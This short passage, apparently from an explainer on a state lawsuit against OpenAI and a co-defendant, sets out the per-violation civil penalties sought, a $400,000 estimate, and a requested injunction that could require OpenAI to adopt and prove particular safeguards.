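The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The state has also asked for an injunction, which could matter much more because the court could order OpenAI to adopt particular safeguards and prove that it has done so.
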